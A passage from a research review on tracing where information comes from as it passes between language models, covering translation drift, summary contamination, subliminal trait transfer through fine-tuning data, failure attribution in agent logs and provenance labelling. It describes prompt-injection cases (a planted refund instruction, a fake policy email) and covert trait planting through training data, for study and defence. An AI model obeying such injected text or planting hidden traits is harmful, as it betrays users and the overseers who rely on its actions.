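In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used much longer chains. They had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, and compared each English version with the original.

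In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. The number stayed the same in every round, although its currency and meaning changed. Someone searching for "50,000" might still find the original article, so a text can contain a clue to its source even when it no longer reports the source accurately.

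The rate of loss depended on the language. When Llama-3.1-8B translated news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In chains that combined several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds of three to five translations each.

The effect of mixing models varied by language. When translating through French, a chain that switched randomly between Llama and Mistral lost more than either model alone. Through Thai, it lost less than Mistral but more than Llama. Having a weak model in the chain may therefore matter more than mixing models, which would fit the sharp drop at Cao and Dou's fourth stage.

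When the model chose tokens with almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised. This makes sense because a text that returns unchanged from one round will probably return unchanged from the next. Accuracy fell more with more randomness, and less with stricter instructions to preserve the meaning.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, tested the effect of an instruction from an earlier experiment. That experiment had passed a message along 15 agents, each told to relay it "as accurately as possible". Without the instruction, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. This drift was not statistically distinguishable from the drift among agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the comparison was imprecise, so the two may differ.

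Cao and Dou asked for a concise summary, so a model that left out a detail may have been following that instruction. A measured rate of loss therefore reflects both the models and their instructions.

### Influence without visible marks

Text can also keep a source's influence after losing the obvious signs of that source. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of online discussions. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other, while the later agents received the same instructions in both. Each later agent read the post it was answering and a running summary written by a model.

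A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. Across 200 pairs with GPT-4o-mini, every summary stayed below the threshold, but later replies averaged 0.141 when the first reply was hostile and 0.001 when it was constructive. A summary that mentions only that the discussion had become heated contains no insult but may prompt an angrier reply.

Some of that gap could come from the hostile post itself, which the next agent read directly. When the researchers removed the post and left only the summary, the gap was still 0.097, but the average toxicity of all the later messages rose by only 0.012. The size of the influence therefore depends heavily on the measure. It also depends heavily on the model, since with Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.015 even when agents read both the summary and the post.

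The summaries had an average toxicity of 0.085 after a hostile reply and 0.0007 after a constructive one. The paper reports that at least 99% of the summaries would pass even at a threshold of 0.03, but that can't be right if the average was 0.085 and no summary reached 0.5. A stricter threshold might therefore catch more summaries than the paper suggests.

Removing toxic text from the posts before a model summarised them reduced the gap from 0.140 to less than 0.001, while rewriting the finished summaries reduced it only to 0.086. Wang, Goyal and colleagues conclude that text has to be cleaned before it is compressed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of timing, because cleaning the posts also changed what the next agents read directly.

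This result is consistent with the data processing inequality. The summary carries information about the hostile post in its description of the conflict, not in words the classifier recognises. An investigator who searched the summaries for toxic language would find little, but could see the effect by comparing complete runs with and without the hostile reply.

### When one model trains on another's text

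A model's text can also influence another model through training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether a trait could also pass through faithful paraphrases in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026). They gave GPT-4.1 nano a favourite animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

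The new student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the teachers paraphrase sentences attacking their favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often and eagles 12.8 points more often. Paraphrases of the same sentences by a neutral teacher didn't increase the preference, so reading about dolphins alone doesn't explain the increase.

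These paraphrases kept the meaning of the original sentences but also carried information about the model that wrote them. If someone traced the student's preference back to a sentence about microscopes, that sentence would be the wrong explanation. The study is limited because it used the same model as teacher and student, tested only animal preferences and relied on models to judge accuracy. But paraphrasing doesn't seem to be a reliable defence, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that students often acquired a trait from paraphrased versions of biased data.

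### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory by freezing each table of weights W₀ and training only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are narrow tables, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r is the number of independent directions in which the weights can change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

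Nief and colleagues used number sequences, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. At rank 32, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a wolf preference mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

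Lawrence Feng replied in July with *subliminal learning happens at every rank*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but lower ranks need larger updates in this set-up. When Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank, models trained at the lowest ranks acquired the trait best. Higher ranks needed more data, and training all the weights could pass on a trait as the number of examples rose towards a million. Adding new examples was more effective than repeating the same 10,000.

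A longer November paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), gives a more general explanation. Regularisation limits how freely training can change a model, for example by using a low rank. After training on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Penalising large weight changes made high-rank students acquire the trait too. Feng and colleagues suggest that these limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than learning their patterns separately.

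*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found little decline at higher LoRA ranks in another model, Qwen3-VL. Training on the teacher's numbers made the trait about 48 times more probable as an answer at rank 8 and 31 times at rank 256. Students trained without LoRA on a cat-loving teacher's numbers also generated cats more often than the original model.

So the effect isn't only an artefact of LoRA, although LoRA can make it much stronger when data is limited. The replies don't overturn the finding that a different system prompt can hide or weaken the effect. It's unclear how far the dispute applies to the paraphrase experiment, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it changes the weights.

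Even when training on a teacher's text changes a student's preferences, the change may not reveal what the teacher preferred. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on text from teachers with different favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how much more probable each possible favourite had become. In 75.3% of 900 tests, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. An investigator who found that a student liked green and looked for a teacher that liked green could therefore pick the wrong one.

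## Can the source be recovered from the logs of a chain?

A complete log of the supplier chain would contain the web pages model A read, A's summary, B's rating and C's recommendation. Researchers have tried to find causes in such logs by asking a model to judge the logs, by following attributions backwards, by changing a step and rerunning the rest, and by combining text matching with counterfactual questions. These methods don't all have the same target, so their scores are hard to compare.

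### The step, the writer and the source

Suppose the forum post about unpaid debts is false, A repeats its claim without mentioning that the post is anonymous, and C advises against signing. The log shows directly that C wrote the recommendation. If a more careful summary from A would have led to different advice, then A's summary is the step that failed. The external source is the forum post.

Most research on logs concerns the failing step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run:

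i* = the smallest i for which the run succeeds once step i is corrected

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. An agent here is a role with its own instructions, and several agents may run on the same model. If the forum post is true and C's advice is sound, the run has no failing step, but the post still drove the advice. A failing step may also have no external source, for example if A misread a figure.

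### Asking a model to judge the transcript

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent and which step caused the failure. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. They showed the model the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports their best results as 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the shorter logs, all three methods with GPT-4o were worse at finding the step than picking one at random, which is right 19% of the time.

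Scores have risen since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared its own method with ten existing ones. The method traces back from the final result, following handoffs between agents and numbers, identifiers and quotations that recur in earlier steps. It then gives the judge model those steps in detail and a brief overview of the rest, in a single call. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the judge, CoLFA found the right step in 46.7% of the 184 logs, using about 7,100 tokens per log. The same model found it in only 9.8% when given each log whole. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA identified the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the right step in 46.2%.

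Leading models can do about as well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6 Terra directly, and it found the step in 52.4% of the shorter logs and 35.7% of the longer ones. The percentages fit test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so it was right in 43 of 91 cases, or 47%. The best of these step scores are just under half, about three times the 2025 figure.

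Long logs remain much harder. CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.8% on logs averaging 8.7 steps but 29.3% on logs averaging 51.6. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, it scored 23.6%, the best result in the comparison. The judge also had less help on LongRCA, where it didn't receive the correct answer to the original task as it did on Who&When. Someone investigating the supplier decision wouldn't know the right answer in advance either.

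### What a correct step means

Who&When's labels are experts' opinions about what would have rescued a run. Liao and colleagues' method has a model make the same kind of judgment. The model maps which steps used which information, selects up to four candidate steps, and judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. The method beat the best earlier step scores in their comparison by 3.45 percentage points on the longer logs and 4.40 on the shorter ones. But no one repairs the step and reruns the system, so these scores measure only agreement with the experts.

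In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replay to check the failures of an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeded if the database ended in the right state. For each failed run, they looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach that state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In the others, the agent had given up, and the researchers labelled the point where it did.

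That point is usually at the end of the log. Always choosing the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases, but accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replay had confirmed a step. Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule based only on position. Several published methods still show a clear advantage on some benchmarks when scored this way. None of the methods they tested had any advantage on runs where the agent gave up.

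### Probing the judge

A judge's activations may contain information that its answer doesn't. Zheng and colleagues ran the Who&When logs through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each step to identify the failing step. On the shorter logs, the probes found it in 37% to 48% of cases, compared with 11% to 24% for each model's best prompting method. On the longer logs, they found it in 18% to 29%, compared with 4% to 18% for prompting.

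The researchers then tried to get this information into the answer. They identified attention heads that tended to attend to the failing step, took a vote among them, and added the winning step number to the heads that most affected the model's answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the shorter logs rose from 14% to 30%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark and the prompted models weren't. A probe could learn where in a log experts tend to mark errors, and the study doesn't check for this with a baseline that uses only position. *ReCast* (2026) found that failing steps were not well separated from others in untrained last-layer activations. This is compatible with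 Zheng and colleagues' result, since they trained their probes and tried every layer. These activations come from the model judging the log, so they don't show what happened inside the models that wrote it.

### Auditors that repeat accusations

When different companies own the stages, an auditor may receive each agent's report instead of a full log. In September 2026, Arslan tested this situation with a simulated supply chain of six agents, from raw-material certification to retail intake. At one of the first five stages, a program inserted a defect, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Each agent's report included its evidence and, if the agent raised an alarm, the stage it suspected. Another model, Qwen3-30B, then had to name the stage where the defect entered.

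The auditor mostly adopted the agents' suspicions. With agents based on GPT-4.1 mini, no agent named the true origin in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditor found the origin 4.1% of the time from the reports, well below the 20% expected from guessing, and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Arslan calculates that, over all cases, the auditor's answers carried 0.065 bits of information about the true stage when it read reports and 1.073 bits when it read documents, out of a possible 2.3.

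Deleting only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" raised accuracy in those cases from 4.1% to 45.2%, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had named the true origin. The deletion also helped leading models when every suspicion was wrong, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. A company that wants an independent audit could therefore log observations and suspicions in separate fields and withhold the suspicions from the auditor.

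The auditor also often failed to filter out false alarms. It accused no one in any of the 7,996 defect-free cases where every agent had stayed silent. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. These results are exploratory and come from a synthetic setting. Arslan had set out to test whether shared responsibility makes agents in longer chains less likely to report problems, and found no such effect.

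### Following attributions backwards

A single pass of context attribution on C's recommendation stops at B's rating. Tokengeist, the system from Tang and colleagues, avoids stopping at the nearest repetition by applying attribution again to whatever it finds:

1. Choose a phrase in the model's answer and score every earlier sentence for its influence on that phrase. The score of a turn is the score of its highest-ranked sentence.
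2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a turn came from the user or the developer, stop there.
4. If the model wrote the turn, repeat the process with that whole turn as the target.
5. If the turn is a tool result, go to the message in which the model called the tool and continue from there.

The search goes back at most eight steps. The program then removes any link whose score is less than 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn. In the airline conversation described earlier, Tokengeist traced the promised refund to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and traced that decision to the customer's health problem and the insurance record.

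The share of sources recovered rose from 18% to 87%, but this measure doesn't account for wrong links. The F1 score for links penalises both wrong and missing links. For Llama and Qwen on the airline and retail conversations, it rose from 17–21% to 40–63%. A version that used only similarity of meaning found 76.5% of the original sources, but its F1 score for links was 14.7%. Repeated searching can therefore reach many sources even with crude scores, but it needs better scores to find the right route.

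The attention-based methods need a forward pass for each step back. The worst-case number of passes grows exponentially with depth, but Tokengeist merges repeated visits to the same turn, so a conversation of average length, about 27 turns, should need fewer than 27 passes.

To adapt the method to the supplier chain, the search at each stage should cover only the text that stage received, and it should stop at web pages. Otherwise, if A found the forum post with a search tool, the fifth rule would carry the trace past the post to A's search request, and from there to the user who asked about the supplier. The post would remain in the graph, but only as an intermediate point. Even a correct path from the post to the advice wouldn't prove that removing the post would change the advice, because dependence isn't transitive.

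### Revealing the log one item at a time

Qian, Wang and colleagues (January 2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, introduced a method called agentic attribution, which uses the order of the log. They reveal the history to the model item by item and measure how each new item changes the probability of the action it eventually took:

gain of item i = log p(action | items 1 to i) − log p(action | items 1 to i − 1)

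They then score the sentences within the most influential items by deleting each sentence and by keeping it alone. Adding the two scores cancels a term, as in SelfCite's reward, and leaves

log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | everything up to that item except the sentence)

In one test, a financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. The user reported that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had saved money and brought in extra income. The assistant later recommended a $1,000 chair, and the method scored the user's report about the laptop highest.

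The order of the items affects their scores. Suppose an action has probability 0.1 without a fact and 0.9 with it. The first item that states the fact gets a score of log 9, or about 2.2, and a later copy gets zero. This helps find where a claim entered the log. But if the action requires two facts together, the second one to appear gets the entire score.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight logs they constructed, all from one Llama-3.1-70B agent, and used the same model to calculate the scores. The method needs token probabilities, and an investigator would have to apply it separately to each model in a chain.

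### Changing a step and running the rest again

Causal Agent Replay (Shah, June 2026) uses experiments instead of judgement. It restores the exact state before a step, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times to estimate the probability of each outcome. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on.

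In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful action is the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

Because redrawing even an irrelevant early step can seem to change the outcome, Shah looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically detectable effect on the outcome. Suppose C advised against signing in the original run. With invented numbers, the reruns might give:

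| Where the rerun begins | Share of reruns that advise against signing |
|---|---|
| A's summary | 55% |
| B's rating, with A's summary unchanged | 60% |
| C's recommendation, with B's rating unchanged | 100% |

The point of commitment is B's rating. Twenty reruns from each stage take 20 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 120 model calls. The same procedure takes 1,100 calls for a log with ten steps.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, with enough reruns, a tiny effect at a later step becomes detectable and moves the point of commitment. Second, redrawing reveals only decisions that could have gone differently by chance. If B gives a high rating every time it reads about unpaid debts, redrawing the rating changes nothing, however much the debts mattered. To test the forum post, the investigator has to replace it and rerun all three models, as in the whole-chain comparison.

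Shah tested the software on small artificial systems with known causes, and it found the decisive step. In a system that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for a third. The estimates totaled 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. These tests confirm that the calculations work, but not that the method finds causes in a real agent's logs.

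### Matching text, then asking a counterfactual question

NeuroTaint, from Cai, Wen and colleagues (April 2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, is designed to name an external source. It looks for a connection between untrusted text and a sensitive action:

1. The user lists the tools that bring in outside text, such as web search, and those that can cause harm, such as sending email.
2. NeuroTaint records which outside text could have reached each sensitive action, including text the agent saved to memory and retrieved in a later session.
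3. It compares that text with the details of the action. It looks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared wording, similar meaning, and similarity to a small part of a long document.
4. If nothing matches, it gives a model the history with the source replaced by neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action.

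The last step covers cases where a source changes what an agent does without supplying any of the content. For example, an email presented as company policy may lead an agent to forward customers' messages that contain none of the policy's text. The model's answer is a prediction, because NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent. The marker also has to be in place before the run, so an investigator who has only ordinary logs can't use it.

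Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks and designed half of the scenarios so that a source would influence an action. NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. FIDES labels data by origin, and it treated a path from a labelled source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence. NeuroTaint's audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and each counterfactual question used 457 tokens.

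The gap makes NeuroTaint look better than it should because FIDES did so poorly. Flagging all 400 scenarios without reading the logs would catch every positive case with 50% precision and give an F1 score of 0.667, which is higher than FIDES's score. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than influence, the two systems were nearly equal.

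NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 positive scenarios, mostly where the agent had rewritten the text several times or stored and retrieved it. It also raised 16 false alarms, mainly where the output covered the same topic as the source or the model could have produced it from general knowledge. Matching text has the same difficulty here as with the pandas page. NeuroTaint detected 37 of the 40 cases that required a counterfactual question.

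The labels describe the design of each scenario, not a measured effect. NeuroTaint's F1 score fell to 0.678 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, partly because the stronger agent sometimes resisted the attack. In those cases, the source had no influence to detect, but the scenario still counted as positive.

### Reading gradients from a different model

If the model that acted is available only through a commercial service, an investigator can't calculate its gradients. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (September 2026) uses small open models as proxies. The investigator asks a specific question about an action, such as where the agent got a reservation number:

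1. A program writes an alternative action that leaves out the part in question, for example going ahead without that number.
2. A small model reads the log and a choice between the real action and the alternative. The program calculates how strongly the model favours the real one, then repeats this with the option labels swapped and averages the results.
3. It takes the gradient of that preference with respect to each token in the log.
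4. It multiplies the size of the gradient by a factor that rises with the token's similarity to the question, and combines these scores for each step.
5. Three small models rank the steps this way. If all three put the same step first, that is the answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses from the steps that at least one of them ranked in its top three.

The researchers tested this on 1,041 questions about logs from GPT-4.1 agents. The method identified the right source for 64.5% of them, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the frontier models they tried, all of which are now several releases old. It took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, while the fastest commercial model took 10.5. When the researchers tried the item-by-item gains from Qian and colleagues on the small models, the right source ranked first in at most 26% of cases, although that method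 doesn't use the question.

The average hides large differences between types of question.

| Question | Proxy method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the action come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The second question is the closest to tracing a fact through the supplier chain, and the proxy method does much worse on it. In 73% of its errors on that question, the method chose a later mention of the information. In one log, a tool returned a customer's postcode at step 12, but the method chose step 17, where the agent reused it. This is the nearest-repetition problem that Tokengeist is meant to solve.

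### Do a proxy's gradients show what moved the original model?

The paper doesn't claim that the proxies find the source that drove the output. Its answer key came from GPT-5.6's annotations of the visible log, which people checked, not from removing sources and rerunning the agent. A proxy can therefore score well by finding the step a careful reader would choose, even if that step didn't drive the output. Careful readers may also disagree about the step. For 17.6% of the questions, at least one reviewer flagged another plausible source.

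A further experiment used logs from Qwen3.5-9B, whose gradients were available. Gradients from two Granite models ranked the right sources higher than Qwen's own gradients did, although the Granite models agreed less often with the actions Qwen had taken. Qwen's gradients should have worked best if the scores measured what influenced its decision, so this result is evidence that the scores measure something else. It isn't conclusive, because gradients measure influence imperfectly even within one model, and the answer key didn't measure influence.

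A proxy still takes little compute and is useful for choosing what to test. An investigator could remove the source it names, rerun the original model and compare the actions. The attention scores in Tokengeist need the same check when one model reads another's conversation. Its airline and retail results described above all come from small open models reading conversations by GPT-4.1. When Tang and colleagues had the small models write the replies themselves, repeated attribution still beat a single pass, but this comparison again measures agreement with annotations.

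### One agent or several models?

Few of these tests resemble the supplier chain.

| Method or test | Whose logs? | What does it name? |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Several agents | The failing step and its agent |
| Arslan's auditors | Six agents running on the same model | The stage where a defect entered |
| Tokengeist | One agent over many turns | Earlier turns, back to the user |
| Agentic attribution | One agent over many steps | An item in the log and its key sentences |
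| Causal Agent Replay | Small artificial systems | A step |
| NeuroTaint | Mostly one agent, with some handoffs between agents or sessions | An external source |
| Proxy gradients | One agent over many steps, plus Who&When | The step or policy passage behind an action |

Arslan's agents didn't read one another's reports. The software passed on the documents with the defect intact, so the experiment shows how an auditor uses reports, but not how a claim changes as models repeat it. In NeuroTaint's main test, every agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

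Methods that find failures in single-agent logs may not work as well on multi-agent logs. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, contains both kinds. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent logs because methods already find nearly all the failures in them, and tests on 1,750 multi-agent logs instead. These logs come from systems with different structures, including one where agents debate and one where they work in sequence. Some logs contain errors that researchers inserted, and *BLADE* (2026) removes metadata that would reveal where those errors are.

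None of these tests traces an external source through several different models and checks the answer by removing that source. Researchers could run such a test with open models. They could plant a false claim in one of A's web pages, run the chain many times with and without that page to measure its effect on C, and then give each method only the logs. Some of the planted pages should have no effect on C, to show how often a method wrongly identifies a page as the source merely because its claim appears in the messages.

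## Can a record of origin travel with the text?

Identifying a source from logs means inferring a link that nobody recorded when the models ran. Developers can instead record the text's origin, or provenance, as the models run. Software can label each piece of text, keep source identifiers and check the finished answer against them, or leave a statistical mark in the wording.

### Labels that spread with the text

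Taint tracking is a security technique in which software marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through later steps. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. The simplest label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A more informative one lists everyone who could have written any part of an item. When a model reads several items, its output gets all their labels:

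label(output) = label(item 1) ∪ label(item 2) ∪ …

The sign ∪ means the union, which contains every name on either list. A separate label can list the people allowed to read an item. When the software combines items, it keeps only the readers named on every item's list, because a text based on two confidential documents should go only to people who may read both.

In the supplier example, the three web pages start with the labels {supplier}, {newspaper} and {forum poster}. Model A reads them all and writes, "Deliveries were late in March." The fact comes from the news report, but the sentence gets all three labels because the software can't tell which page Model A used.

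| Text | What its author had read | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A's sentence about late deliveries | All three pages | Supplier, newspaper, forum poster |
| A's sentence about unpaid debts | All three pages | Supplier, newspaper, forum poster |
| B's rating | A's summary | Supplier, newspaper, forum poster |
| C's recommendation | B's rating | Supplier, newspaper, forum poster |

A union never gets smaller, so B and C can't remove a name. If A had read 40 pages by different writers, every sentence in the chain would carry 40 names. The label can still rule sources out. If the software tracks everything the models read, a page missing from the label can't have reached the text through their contexts, although it could have through training.

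For security, ruling sources out is often enough. Before an agent makes a payment, for example, FIDES checks whether any untrusted text could have influenced the request, and blocks the payment if so. Cai and colleagues used FIDES to explain answers when they compared it with NeuroTaint, but it wasn't designed for that.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model

FIDES slows the spread of labels by hiding text from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. If a tool returns text that is less trusted than the planner's context, the software stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can tell a tool to send the variable's contents to someone without reading them itself. If a task requires reading the text, a separate model with no tools reads it and puts its answer in a new variable.

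The same idea could keep labels apart in the supplier chain. A could summarise each page in a separate call, so that each summary had one label, and ordinary software could join the summaries. The paragraph about debts would then carry only the forum poster's name. But B has to read all three paragraphs to rate the supplier, so its rating would still get all three labels.

Restricting the format of the answer also limits untrusted text. Costa and colleagues include the format in the label because the format limits how much information can pass. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice between "low", "medium" and "high" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An attacker can't fit a new instruction into so few bits, so a developer may decide to let the agent act on the answer even though it came from an untrusted page. But one bit can be enough to decide the outcome. If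 A could report only "high risk" or "low risk", the forum post might still be the reason C advised against signing.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without restricted formats, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES when it enforced its rules. When nobody was attacking, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four applications without the rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the rules, and its 8-point lead grew to 16 points with the stronger model o1. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, uses the same kind of labels and also checks each tool call before it runs.

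### Missing an influence or marking everything

Narrower labels risk leaving out a source that mattered. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so it misses some influences on what an agent does. Suppose an agent adds the supplier to a list of approved firms unless a web page mentions debts. If the page mentions them, the agent leaves the list unchanged, and nothing in the list carries the page's label even though the page is the reason the supplier is missing. Costa and colleagues chose not to cover such cases because doing so would forbid nearly every useful action after an agent had read confidential data.

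The opposite error is naming every source. If one of 40 pages drove the recommendation, a label listing all 40 includes the right one along with 39 false leads. Labelling each sentence with the page it most resembles would give a much shorter list but miss a page that had only made A leave something out.

One compromise combines labels with context attribution. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that estimates which inputs influenced a response, then has the model write a new response from those inputs alone. A shorter label covering only those inputs is correct for the new response, because the model received nothing else. But the new response may differ from the original, so its label doesn't show which inputs drove the original.

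Exact tracking works best where no model processes the data. *PACE* (2026), another system for controlling agents, can follow an identifier through tools that pass a value unchanged, but its coverage is narrow because identifiers "do not survive the model". A model receives the identifier as part of the text and may drop it or attach it to the wrong claim. The models in Cao and Dou's chains had to reproduce the whole record themselves, and often failed. Software outside the model can preserve the label perfectly, but it has to treat everything the model read as if the model had used it.

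### Labelling weak evidence

A label that names the page may still misrepresent the evidence. If the newspaper took its report of unpaid debts from the forum post, the label lists two sources for a claim with one origin. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested how models handle this. They wrote 100 sets of five pages about invented subjects, such as a town supposedly founded in 1204. All five pages in each set traced back to one weak source, for example an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. In 96 matching sets, at least two independent records supported the claim.

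Seven of the twelve models presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5% while still accepting most of the well-supported claims. So some models can already detect a weak origin when given the pages.

The handoff between models is a separate problem. Asked directly about the evidence, GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a label reduced that to 3. Jiao and colleagues also tested the model that made this error most often. It still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established when shown which page cited which, but none when given the verdict. In the supplier chain, a field reading "one anonymous source" would likewise help B more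 than a list of page names.

This is strong evidence that a short label can survive a handoff that prose doesn't. However, someone has to judge the source correctly first, and the label indicates only the quality of the evidence, not whether it changed the answer.

### Checking the source an answer names

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and their software can keep an identifier with each tool's output. Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, use these identifiers to check the finished answer:

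1. A program splits the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it picks the source whose text is closest in meaning.
3. A small model judges whether that source supports the claim, and the program checks that any numbers, dates or doses in the claim also appear in the source.
4. The program compares the source it picked with the one the answer names. It blocks the answer if they conflict or if any claim lacks support.

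In the ProvenanceGuard example, an answer cites a patient's chart for the finding that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. The finding is in a journal abstract, and the chart doesn't mention it. A checker that pools all the evidence would accept the claim, but ProvenanceGuard should reject the attribution.

ProvenanceGuard picked the right source for 85.8% of 260 medical claims when there were at most two possible sources. A harder test in the same June 2026 paper used roughly ten candidates per claim, many on the same topic. There it picked the exact source 50.3% of the time, far better than guessing, but only 22.9% of its results were right about both the source and how it related to the claim. When another patient's record or another part of the chart covered the same topic, it found the right source in 39.2% of cases. Other models trained for the task reached up to 70.7% on a slightly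 different set of claims.

The program also caught all 50 errors that the researchers planted by swapping "the chart" and "the literature". Those two kinds of source are easy to tell apart, so the result is only weak evidence that the program could choose correctly between two similar web pages. About a third of the claims it blocked in the easier test were false alarms, because they had adequate support. A repair program got all 173 blocked answers in the full collection past the checker, but in 144 cases it used a cautious reply that made no factual claim.

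Numbers are hard to trace by value alone, because a figure such as 0.5 can easily appear in dozens of files. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested this on papers written by AI research agents, looking for each reported number in the agents' files. A check that only looked for a matching value accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source or had no source. A stricter check that also considered the context around each number accepted 85 of 211 claims, and 78 of those were traceable.

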